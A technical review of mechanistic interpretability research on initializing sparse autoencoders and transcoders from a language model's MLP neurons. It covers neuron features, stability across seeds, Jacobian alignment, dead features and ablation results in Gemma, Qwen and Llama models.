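These controls test whether the shared start explains the agreement. Testing whether SAE-MD discovers features requires runs with different starts that all come from the weights. One simple way to create them is to add separate random noise to the output vectors in each run. If the noise is as long as the vector itself, two runs' starting decoders have a similarity of about 0.5. A rise to nearly 1.0 would mean that training had made the decoders converge, and their similarity to the original output vectors would show whether they had returned to those vectors or moved elsewhere.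 If the similarity stayed near 0.5, the original result came from copying.

A harder test would be to start one run from layer 12's output vectors and another from layer 5's. If both runs learned the same features, that would be good evidence that the data determine them, and it would mean the choice of layer hardly matters. If they learned different features but scored equally on benchmarks, each set would be repeatable, but there would be no reason to consider one more correct than the other. Paulo and Belrose explain seed dependence similarly, as the result of a loss function with many local optima. A fixed start makes training end at the same optimum each time, but it doesn't show that this optimum is better than the others.

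*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, recommends reporting feature stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. In SAE-MD, changing the seed doesn't change the initial decoder, so features that barely moved from their starting values could score almost perfectly on this test. The test is only informative if the starting decoder varies too.

### A fixed start can still be useful

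A repeatable dictionary saves labeling work even if its features aren't uniquely correct. Researchers usually lose their labels for thousands of features when they retrain an SAE, because the features change and their order is arbitrary. With SAE-MD, feature 500 starts from the same neuron's output vector in every run. If it stays close to its counterpart in other runs, researchers can keep the old label after checking it, or see how a different penalty or dataset changed that feature.

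Fixing the random seed provides part of this benefit, but it didn't keep most features matched in Li's experiment, while SAE-MD's features stayed matched. If this also holds at the other four sparsity levels, it is a practical advantage regardless of the cause.

A fine-tuned model usually has nearly the same weights as the original, so SAE-MD would start from nearly the same vectors on both. Matching features would be easy to find, but they wouldn't prove that fine-tuning had left the model's features unchanged. A fixed start also hides variation between runs. When a feature appears in only some runs of an ordinary SAE, researchers know to treat it with caution, but a feature that SAE-MD misses may be missing from every run.

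Gerasimov and colleagues' method of pooling features from several randomly initialized SAEs keeps more of that information, because it selects features that different runs find independently. Their pooled SAE scored 0.673 on sparse probing and 0.850 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.656 and 0.818 for an ordinary SAE, but it was slightly worse at spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Pooling requires several full training runs, though four were enough to select mostly reproducible features, while SAE-MD requires only one. A team using SAE-MD could still train a few randomly initialized SAEs once and record which SAE-MD features reappear in them.

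## Do randomly initialized transcoders find the model's neurons anyway?

Randomly initialized transcoders learn close copies of many of the MLP's neurons, and runs with different seeds mostly copy the same ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these copies neuron features. A random start contains no information about the neurons, so training must have produced the copies. That makes them better evidence than the agreement between SAE-MD runs, whose decoders started out identical.

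### What counts as a neuron feature

A transcoder feature is a neuron feature if its encoder matches one of a neuron's two effective encoders and its decoder matches the same neuron's output vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski require a cosine similarity above 0.6 for some results and above 0.7 for others. Such matches can't be due to chance, since a random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with the nearest effective encoder in Gemma 3 4B.

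On a plot of encoder similarity against decoder similarity, neuron features usually form a separate cluster, but the threshold still matters. In a test on Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski took features whose decoders closely matched a neuron and checked whether the neuron's activation predicted when the feature fired. Features with encoder similarity above 0.7 had a typical AUROC of about 0.98 or higher. Those between 0.5 and 0.7 had a typical AUROC of about 0.66, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, though this group had only 15 features. Counts at the 0.6 threshold therefore probably include some features that don't behave like their neurons.

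Even features that match a neuron well are not exact copies of it. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features typically fire about a third as often as their neurons, on a subset of the same inputs.

### How common neuron features are

The table shows the average share of neuron features in 13 public transcoders at the 0.7 threshold. "Early" and "late" are the first and second halves of the model's layers. Some Gemma 3 models have two transcoders, one with fewer active features per token (sparse) and one with more (dense).

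| Model | Dictionary, early | Dictionary, late | Activations, early | Activations, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, sparse | 2.1% | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B, dense | 4.9% | 6.7% | 46% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B, sparse | 2.6% | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, dense | 6.7% | 11.2% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B, sparse | 2.5% | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B, sparse | 3.9% | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
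| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5.5% | 7.1% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.6% | 7.9% | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5% | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4% | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23.9% | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

Neuron features make up a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of activations, because they fire much more often than other features. In late layers, they account for more than half of all activations in seven of the 13 transcoders. Their share of activations is higher in late layers than in early ones for every model except Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

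Shabalin and Piotrowski also report higher figures, using the 0.6 threshold and a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model. There, neuron features account for 58% of activations in Gemma 3 1B and 83% in Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has about three times as many neurons per layer, but both transcoders have 262,144 features, so neuron features can make up more of the larger model's dictionary.

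The training recipe matters too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Neuron features made up 13–25% of activations in the TopK transcoders, depending on width, and about 47% in the JumpReLU transcoders.

Neuron features are also common among the features that matter for particular predictions. An attribution graph traces which features led the model to its next token. For all nine transcoders tested, neuron features made up at least 38% of the feature nodes in these graphs in the last third of the layers, and at most 33% in the first third.

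### What two random starts have in common

To measure stability, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token. The two runs in a pair differed only in the random seed for the initial weights. A feature is shared if it matches a feature in the other run above 0.7 on both the encoder and the decoder. The last column below gives the number of shared features that are not neuron features.

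| Width | Shared | Neuron features | Both | Shared, but not neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

In the narrowest transcoder, 94% of the neuron features reappeared in the other run, compared with about 9% of the remaining features. In the transcoder with a million features, the figures were 91% and about 1%.

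More frequent firing, which gives a feature more training, doesn't seem to explain why neuron features are more likely to reappear. In the narrowest transcoder, they made up a quarter of the dictionary and a quarter of the activations, so on average they fired no more often than the other features, yet they were about ten times as likely to reappear.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that wider transcoders don't discover many new stable features, because the number of shared features only roughly doubled while the dictionary grew about 32-fold. However, the shared features that aren't neuron features increased fivefold, so widening the dictionary does find more of them, though inefficiently. In the million-feature dictionary, they slightly outnumbered the shared neuron features.

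### Which features match the MLP's computation

Jacobian alignment compares how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski summed the Jacobians of all of a transcoder's active features and found an alignment of about 0.3. The sum over the neuron features alone gave the same value, while the sum over the other features gave only about 0.05. Six Gemma Scope transcoders showed a similar pattern, with the non-neuron group usually at around 0.1 and higher only in the last few layers.

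This test might seem to favor neuron features by construction, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. At a given input it has the form

J = Σ s_i v_i w_iᵀ

where w_i is the direction to which neuron i responds, v_i is its output vector, and s_i is how steeply it responds. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the w_i are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and that the same is true of the v_i. Multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives their overlap, which is the numerator of the cosine similarity. A feature that copies neuron 1 has an overlap of s₁ with J. A feature that reads an equal mix of n neurons' input directions, and writes an equal mix of their output vectors, has an overlap of

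(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n)/n

The mixed feature scores as high as the copy if all n neurons respond equally steeply, and 1/n as high if only one responds. The test therefore doesn't penalize features that represent groups of neurons, as long as the neurons in a group are active together. The low score of the non-neuron features suggests that most of them don't correspond closely to such groups.

The Jacobian only describes small changes, though, so removing a feature entirely is a different test. Shabalin and Piotrowski removed features in Llama 3.1 8B, where addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18. They selected 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the output space as these neurons. Of these features, 63 had decoders that closely matched a neuron, and the other 24 matched less well.

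| Removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 well-matched features | 75.2% |
| The 24 other features | No noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 less aligned features are probably artifacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the 63 neuron-like features lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. The 24 features apparently carry information about addition that the model can use when the neuron-like ones are gone, so the experiment doesn't show that the 24 are meaningless.

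### How far features move from a random start

Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the initial weights of TopK transcoders with 262,144 features and compared them with the weights after 15,000 training steps. The median cosine similarity between a neuron feature's encoder and its starting direction was almost zero. For the other features, the median was 0.48, and the values were spread almost evenly over the whole range.

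Part of this difference follows from the definition. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any given neuron's effective encoder, so if the trained encoder has a similarity of 0.7 with the neuron, its similarity with the starting direction can be at most √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71. A neuron feature must therefore have moved during training. But the median similarity with the starting direction is near zero, so these features moved much further than the definition requires. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the features' higher firing rate doesn't fully explain the movement.

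For the typical other feature, the trained encoder has a cosine similarity of 0.48 with its starting direction. The two are about 61 degrees apart, and the starting direction accounts for only 23% of the trained encoder's squared length. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the other features as barely moving, which fits those with a similarity above 0.8 but not the typical one.

Leftover similarity to the random start can also hide agreement between runs. Suppose two runs learn the same direction for a feature, but each encoder keeps a similarity c with its own random start. The similarity between the two encoders is then 1 − c². At c = 0.48 it is 0.77, which passes the 0.7 threshold, but any feature with c above about 0.55 would count as unshared even though the learned part was identical. If c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 45% of the non-neuron features would be above that cutoff.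 Some of them may have learned nothing useful, but the low percentage of shared features doesn't prove it.

Encoder vectors that start longer should stay closer to their initial direction during training. The TopK transcoders began with encoder vectors of length 0.577 at every width. In the JumpReLU runs, the default length shrinks as the dictionary grows, and is about 0.1 at 262,144 features. If training adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.3 to each, the TopK vector ends with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to its initial direction, and the JumpReLU vector with only 0.32.

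Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one JumpReLU transcoder with the longer initial vectors to separate the effect of scale from that of the training method. Most of its active features still turned far from their starting directions, including those that weren't neuron features. Only the dead features kept a wide spread of similarities. So a large initial scale is not enough to keep active features near a random start. The two training pipelines also differ in code, learning rate and loss, and the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

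With the default scale, the JumpReLU runs left many features unused. At a million features, 66% of the non-neuron features ended with a decoder vector shorter than 0.1, while every neuron feature stayed active. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the small initial scale combined with the sparsity penalty. Only 262,000 of the million features fired on the evaluation data, compared with 895,000 in the main TopK pipeline. Using JumpReLU instead of TopK can't fully explain this difference, because a TopK transcoder trained with the JumpReLU code had only 111,000 active features at the same width and k as the main pipeline.

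Comparing initializations by their number of active features can be misleading, because a feature that contributes little may die under one recipe but keep firing in a partly random direction under another.

### SAEs and student networks find neurons too

A transcoder receives the same input as the neurons it copies, which might make those neurons easy to find. An SAE trained on the MLP's output receives only the sum of the neurons' contributions. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two such SAEs, each with 262,144 features, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts. They counted a feature as matching a neuron if both its encoder and its decoder matched the neuron's output vector, using a looser threshold of 0.5.

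About 4.4% of the features matched a neuron, and these accounted for 19% of activations. Of the features that matched a neuron, 83% reappeared in the other run, compared with 1.2% of the rest. Neuron-matching features made up 76% of the features the two runs shared.

This supports the idea behind SAE-MD for SAEs on the MLP's output, but not for SAEs on the running vector, the kind 菊谷 and colleagues used.

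Training from a random start doesn't recover every neuron, even when a perfect copy is possible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated MLPs, which they call students, to imitate the layer-17 MLP of Gemma 3 4B. The largest student had the same structure and the same number of neurons (10,240) as the original. After 80,000 training steps, it had matched 72.6% of the original neurons at the 0.7 threshold and 52.2% at 0.9.

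| Student's neurons | Original neurons matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The students usually recovered the most active neurons, measured by average squared activation. This measure predicted which neurons a student would match with an AUROC of 0.73 for the largest student and 0.94 for the smallest.

As the students got smaller, reconstruction worsened much more slowly than matching. The FVU rose only from 0.023 in the largest student to 0.152 in the smallest, even though the smallest had matches for almost none of the original neurons. Small students evidently approximate the layer by other means, and a neuron's function can survive without a close copy of that neuron. For example, one original neuron fires on opening parentheses in asides. The student with 2,560 neurons had no good match for it, but several neurons that respond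 to other punctuation together pushed the output in the original neuron's direction at the right times.

Extra width seems to help training find the original neurons. In experiments on tiny networks in *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), students the same size as the original network never got their loss below 0.01 in ten attempts. Students with eight times as many neurons recovered the original network, with one or two extra neurons left after a procedure that grouped and pruned the surplus. Transcoders show a similar trend. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of neurons whose output vector matched at least one feature's decoder rose from 78% at 32,000 features to 93% at 256,000, and then leveled off.

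### Stable features that are not neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski present neuron features as most of what transcoders learn reliably. This is true of the TopK runs at most widths, but not of their JumpReLU runs. All the transcoders below have 262,144 features and are from the same layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Training | Neuron features | Shared between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, main pipeline | 14,000 | 21,000 |
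| TopK, JumpReLU code | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| JumpReLU | 13,000 | 67,000 |

Even if every neuron feature in the JumpReLU run was shared, at least 54,000 other features were shared too, about 80% of the shared total. These can't be leftovers of the initialization, because the two runs had different random starts. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they don't explain or characterize these features.

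Some disagreement between TopK runs may also matter less than it seems to. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize unstable SAE features in one run, and it worked almost as well on another because the features occupied similar regions in both. If this is also true of transcoders, many of the unmatched features could be different descriptions of the same content.

Stability across seeds still doesn't show that the MLP computes a feature. A memorizing feature like the one in Olah's toy model could easily appear with every seed. The Gemma Scope transcoders also use JumpReLU, and their non-neuron features added very little Jacobian alignment, but that was measured for all of those features together. Measuring the alignment of the 54,000 stable ones separately would show more directly whether they are part of the MLP's computation or only help reconstruct its output.

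### Word pairs

Word pairs such as "social security" are the clearest case of a concept that transcoder features capture but single neurons don't. In the test on Gemma 3 4B, 75.6% of the chosen transcoder features had the pair in their strongest example, and none of the neurons did.

The result depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. The 75.6% comes from Gemma Scope. On Qwen 3 4B, a plain TopK transcoder passed the same test for 2.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 0.6% for neurons. A TopK transcoder with a Matryoshka objective, which also trains the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest, passed for 21.7%.

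The information about word pairs is spread over several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained classifiers to distinguish text containing each pair from text containing only one of its two words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.891 with one neuron, 0.991 with eight neurons, and 0.988 with a single transcoder feature.

This suggests that early layers represent many specific concepts with groups of neurons. It doesn't contradict the results on neuron features, which are strongest in late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses the word-pair features or whether the transcoder just makes the information easier to read.

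### Are neurons good units of analysis?

Finding neurons in a dictionary is useful only if neurons are useful units for analyzing the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. If the kept neurons form a good circuit, the model still gives the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one, and removing those neurons instead eliminates that difference.

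About 200 neurons were enough to do both almost perfectly, about as many units as circuits of SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, which required circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the MLP's hidden neurons, along with a newer method of estimating each neuron's effect. With the older method, SAE features still had an advantage.

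They then looked at questions such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" For this one, they found 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into groups for concepts such as Texas, capitals and Austin. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron that responds to mentions of state capitals made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. This shows that some neurons have a clear causal role, but it provides less evidence about the 234 that the researchers didn't select.

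*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki et al., 2025) compares neurons with learned features on SAEBench. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, automatic descriptions predicted the activity of neurons with a score of 0.710, compared with 0.782 for SAE features and 0.790 for transcoder features. Keeping only the ten most active neurons per token raised the neuron score to 0.772. But neurons in a Gemma with random weights scored 0.679, so the whole range is narrow, and similar scores are weak evidence that two sets of features are equally good.

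Other comparisons favor learned features more clearly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) found 100 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons, and *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports interpretability scores about four times higher for SAE features. The gain from keeping only the ten most active neurons suggests that weak activations explain some of this gap.

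Ye and colleagues also matched the decoders of a transcoder with 16,384 features to the neurons' output vectors. Only 3.2% of the features had a similarity above 0.9 with any neuron, and 66% had no similarity above 0.3. One of the researchers inspected a sample of these unmatched features and found that 28% responded to recognizable concepts. The rest responded to surface patterns or to nothing clear.

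The 66% is probably too high. The search uses only the largest positive similarity, but a gated neuron's activation can also be strongly negative, and a feature that copies its negative side has a similarity near −1 with the neuron's output vector. Such a feature would probably count as unmatched. The 0.9 threshold for a match is also much stricter than Shabalin and Piotrowski's. But these two choices probably don't account for all the unmatched features, and the recognizable concepts among them are hard to dismiss as noise.

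Learned features may correspond to groups of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds features directly from sets of neurons that are active together. These features performed about as well as SAE features on interpretability benchmarks and were better for steering the model's output. The same neurons contributed to several features, as one would expect if the model represents a word pair or a color with a combination of neurons that also have other uses.

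### What this implies for a start at the neurons

Training from random numbers already leads many features to neurons, so initializing features at the neurons should save some training. The benefit is likely to be larger at smaller widths. With 256,000 features, a randomly initialized transcoder already finds the output vectors of 93% of the neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which leaves few to add. With 32,000 features it misses 22%, so starting at the neurons could add more.

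Initializing a transcoder from the model's neurons risks displacing features that aren't close to any neuron. A randomly initialized JumpReLU transcoder has at least 54,000 stable features of this kind. Counting how many of them reappear after neuron initialization would show whether they survived, which a higher count of neuron features would not. The risk is probably greatest in early layers, where single neurons don't capture specific concepts such as word pairs and usually account for a smaller share of the transcoder's activity.

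## What changes when a transcoder starts from the model's neurons?

Starting a transcoder at the model's neurons leaves fewer dead features in sparse dictionaries and makes many more features resemble neurons, but it can slightly worsen reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this by starting each encoder row near a randomly chosen neuron's effective encoder and setting the decoder to zero. They don't report whether two runs started this way share more features than two randomly initialized runs.

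### The comparison with random starts

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neuron initialization with random initialization on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, using three seeds per setting. They used their main codebase to train TopK transcoders on both models, for about 490 million tokens per run. They used a second codebase to train JumpReLU and TopK transcoders on Gemma only, with a sparsity penalty based on a recipe from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The dictionaries ranged from about 32,000 to a million features. The TopK transcoders kept 32, 64 or 128 features active per token, and the JumpReLU ones about 30.

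In the narrowest Gemma dictionaries, fewer than two features on average start at each effective encoder. That average rises to about 13 at 262,144 features and about 50 at a million, so in wide dictionaries neuron initialization mostly supplies extra copies of the same encoders.

### Dead features and training speed

Neuron initialization clearly reduced the number of dead features when k was below 64. There was less to gain at higher k, where fewer features were dead even with random initialization. In randomly initialized Gemma transcoders with a million features, about 754,000 were active at k = 32, 895,000 at k = 64 and 939,000 at k = 128. With 262,144 features, all but about 1,000 were active at k = 128.

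A likely reason for the improvement is that neurons have extreme activations. A TopK feature learns only from inputs on which its activation is among the k largest. A typical neuron is close to zero on most inputs and strongly active on a few, so a feature that reads the same direction has a good chance of being in the top k on those few.

The length of the starting vectors may also matter. In the second codebase, randomly initialized encoder vectors are short in wide dictionaries, and Shabalin and Piotrowski partly blame this for the many features that stop firing. They don't say whether they rescaled the neuron directions to the same length. If they didn't, some of the improvement in that codebase could come from longer vectors rather than better directions. They also didn't compare neuron initialization with initialization methods based on data, some of which also leave very few dead features.

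Shabalin and Piotrowski write that a transcoder initialized from the model's neurons reaches the same loss faster than one initialized randomly, but they give no figure for the time saved.

### Reconstruction and predictions

The final measurements don't fully support the claim of equal loss. All three transcoders below have 262,144 features and come from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Start | k | FVU | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment |
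|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Neurons | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Random | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 | 0.276 |

At k = 32, the FVU was 7% higher with neuron initialization. The losses may have been closer in other settings. A run can also improve faster at first and still end up slightly worse, as some of Peigné's dictionaries did when they started from data samples.

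One possible cause of the higher FVU is that several of the 13 copies of a direction still fire together at the end of training, taking up places among the 32 active features without adding much. Counting how often features initialized from the same neuron fire together would test this.

The other two measures improved, with KL divergence falling by 10% and Jacobian alignment rising by 6%. But keeping the random start and doubling k improved both about four times as much and also lowered the FVU. The table has one value per setting and no spread between seeds, so differences as small as those at k = 32 might not hold up in new runs.

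The gain in Jacobian alignment is also small compared with what the neurons achieve by themselves. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, keeping only the most active neurons gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than Google's transcoders at the same sparsity.

Part of the shortfall comes from the limited rank of a transcoder's Jacobian, which initialization can't change. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replaced the features with units that each apply a small matrix to the input, so the Jacobian's rank can be much higher than the number of active units. Alignment was substantially higher than with ordinary transcoders at the same L0. They also found that ordinary transcoders' alignment seemed to get worse as the dictionary grew. They describe these results as preliminary.

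### Two very different alignment figures

In a Gemma transcoder with about 256,000 features, neuron initialization made the features match neurons much more closely. The share of encoders with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% with random initialization to 92% with neuron initialization, and the share of decoders rose from 12% to 93%.

However, Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that about 69% of the features in a neuron-initialized transcoder are not neuron features. Part of the gap between this result and the first count comes from a stricter definition. A neuron feature's encoder and decoder must both match the same neuron with a similarity above 0.6, while the first count checks each separately against a threshold of 0.5. A decoder with a similarity of 0.55 therefore counts as a match only in the first count, and 70% of its squared length is orthogonal to the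 neuron's output vector.

The definitions can't explain all the discrepancies, though. In the scatter plot behind the 69% figure, about 98% of encoders have a similarity above 0.6, yet the reported share above 0.5 is 92%. Raising the threshold can't increase the share, so the 98% and 92% figures must come from different runs or different sets of features.

The activation shares differ even more. With a random start, features that match a neuron on at least one side account for about 13% of activations in the scatter plot, whereas aligned features account for 65% in the first count. This may be because one figure is based on how often features fire and the other on the sum of their activation strengths.

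The stricter count better indicates how many neurons the dictionary copies. By that count, neuron features rose from 8% of the dictionary (about 21,000) to 30% (about 79,000). The layer has only 20,480 effective encoders, and a random start at this width already finds the output vectors of about 93% of the neurons. So most of the additional neuron features must duplicate neurons that a random start would have found anyway.

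### What training kept and what it learned

If the noise added to each encoder is a tenth as long as the neuron's direction, the encoder starts with a similarity of 0.995 to that direction. Nearly all encoders therefore pass the 0.5 threshold before training, and 92% still pass afterward. Shabalin and Piotrowski present the 92% as encoder structure that the standard objective cannot learn, but that structure came from the initialization.

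The encoders stayed close to their starting directions, which is still weak evidence in favor of neurons. In the TopK transcoders with random starts, only about half of the encoders kept a similarity above 0.5 to their starting direction. Encoders that start from neurons may keep their directions more often because those directions suit the task better, or because the starting vectors were longer.

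Encoders can also stay close to their initial weights because the data barely constrain them. Suppose one entry of the input varies by about 10 and another by about 0.1, independently of each other. Two features with encoder weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) on these entries have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but their values on these inputs have a correlation of 0.998, so replacing one with the other would hardly change the training loss.

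*Sparse MLP Distillation* describes a real case of this. A randomly initialized student network learned to imitate an MLP layer of a small story-writing model under a sparsity penalty, using four times as many neurons as the original layer. About 29% of the student's features had decoders that closely matched an original neuron. The encoders of these features had an average similarity of only 0.15 to the same neurons, yet the activation of one feature examined in detail had a correlation of 0.989 with that of its matching neuron.

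The post suggests that encoders are harder to learn than decoders. In a toy test with a single neuron, the decoder converged quickly, while the encoder's similarity stayed around 0.3. When the decoder could have any length, the encoder's similarity eventually reached 1, but much later. This makes the encoder a sensible side to initialize. It also means that a feature can act like a neuron without having a matching encoder, so counting only features with matching encoders will miss some of these.

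The decoders are more informative about learning than the encoders because they start at zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that decoder alignment varied more than encoder alignment in all their experiments with neuron-based training. About 30% of the features learned a decoder close to the output vector of the neuron they read from. For another 68%, the encoder stayed close to a neuron but the decoder did not end up close to that neuron's output vector.

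Even the matching decoders depend on the initialization, because the encoder determines which inputs a decoder learns from. The match confirms that the neuron contributes something on those inputs, but not that training would have led to this neuron without the initialization.

### Keeping features near neurons during training

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried two methods that keep using the neurons after the first step. In the first, the Neuron Feature Transcoder, a feature can fire only when its parent neuron is highly active. With k = 32, the 64 most active neurons supply 16 candidate features each, or 1,024 in total. The transcoder keeps the four strongest per neuron, which leaves at most 256, and then keeps the 32 strongest of those active.

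Each feature also adds a learned multiple of its parent neuron's effective encoder to its own encoder. The combined encoder is in effect w + s·n, where w is the feature's own encoder, n is the neuron's effective encoder and s is the learned multiple. Skipping most of the dictionary could in principle make the computation 160 times faster, but reading the weights from memory limits the practical speedup to about a factor of two.

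The second method, the Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss, follows neuron initialization with a loss term that draws each feature toward a combination of its four closest neurons. It adds up these neurons' vectors, weighted by their similarities s₁ to s₄, and measures the cosine similarity c between the feature and this sum. The new term is

L = −0.05 Σ (c_enc + c_dec)

where the sum runs over all features. If the neuron vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, then c = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²). A feature with similarities 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0 has c = 0.67. The loss pushes it to drop whatever lies outside the two neurons. If it did so completely and kept their proportions, the similarities would become 0.89 and 0.45.

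Such a feature would count as a neuron feature for the first neuron, although a fifth of its squared length comes from the second. So a higher count under this loss doesn't necessarily mean more copies of single neurons.

All three transcoders below have k = 32, and the neuron features pass the 0.6 threshold on both sides.

| Method | Neuron features in dictionary | Neuron features in activations | FVU | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment |
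|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron initialization only | 30% | 30% | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Neuron Feature Transcoder | 44% | 63% | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss | 31% | 69% | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |

The paper's text says that 67% of features have both the encoder and decoder aligned with the reconstruction loss. The scatter plot's labels instead appear to give 67% as the share with only the encoder aligned, and the table follows the plot.

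Both methods made neuron features account for most activations, but neither improved much on neuron initialization alone. The Neuron Feature Transcoder had nearly the same KL divergence and a higher FVU. Adding the reconstruction loss increased the FVU only slightly, but made the KL divergence worse than even the random start's 1.29. Closer agreement with neurons evidently doesn't guarantee better predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski halved the usual learning rate for these two methods because training was less stable, which may explain some of the differences.

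### Do the copies become more specific?

The argument for copying neurons is that each copy will specialize in one of the things its neuron responds to. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in several ways, and random initialization did about as well as neuron initialization, or better.

The first test measured how often a feature fires together with the neuron it most resembles. When a feature fired in the randomly initialized transcoder, its closest neuron was among the layer's 128 most active neurons 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. With neuron initialization, which moved nearly every encoder close to a neuron, the figure was only slightly higher, at 66%.

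Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at the next three closest neurons to each feature. At least one of these was active 77% of the time with random initialization, 70% with neuron initialization, and 57% with the Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss. The loss was meant to make each feature a combination of a few neurons, but they suggest that it instead moved features toward their closest neuron and away from the other three.

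For the next two tests, they collected up to 4,096 strong activations for each of 50 random neurons. They grouped these activations by the most active feature among those closest to the neuron. They then showed a language-model judge ten text excerpts from each of two groups and asked it which group another excerpt came from, so guessing would be right half the time.

In the second version of the test, the judge saw text that strongly activated the four other neurons closest to each group, instead of examples from the groups. This version tests whether a few neurons are enough to describe what a group is about.

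| Grouping | Accuracy with the group's own examples | Accuracy with examples from nearby neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 93.7% | 73.1% |
| Neuron initialization | 91.8% | 62.9% |
| Neuron Feature Transcoder | 91.8% | 59.8% |
| Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss | 92.7% | 65.7% |
| k-means, without a transcoder | 93.3% | 76.4% |

The differences in the first column are small, and all methods produced groups that the judge could tell apart. In the second column, neuron initialization scored ten percentage points lower than random initialization, a gap more than twice the standard error of the difference. An encoder that stays close to one neuron may contain little information about which other neurons matter. Simple k-means clustering of neuron activations did best on this test, so finding such groups doesn't require a transcoder.

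Whether more neuron features are desirable depends on the purpose. Shabalin and Piotrowski value them because they account for most of the Jacobian alignment. *Sparse MLP Distillation* treats them as a failure to separate meanings and describes them as no better than the original neurons. In its hand ratings, they scored much lower than the student's other features. Neuron initialization is better suited to Jacobian alignment than to separating meanings.

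### A layer with as many neurons as the dictionary has features

In wide transcoders for Gemma, neuron initialization mostly adds copies of neurons that a randomly initialized transcoder already learns. There is more room for improvement in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP layer with many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders with k = 32 on layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. This layer has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, each with 512 neurons, or 131,584 in total. At a threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up 15.8% of the dictionary with random initialization and 30.7% with neuron initialization. The share of neurons with at least one such feature rose from 25.6% to 44.0%, an increase of about 24,000 neurons.

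Initialization also changed which neurons the transcoder represented. Randomly initialized transcoders were more likely to represent neurons that fire often, and firing frequency predicted whether a neuron was represented, with an AUROC of 0.79. With neuron initialization, the AUROC fell to 0.63, so the transcoders apparently included more of the rarely active neurons.

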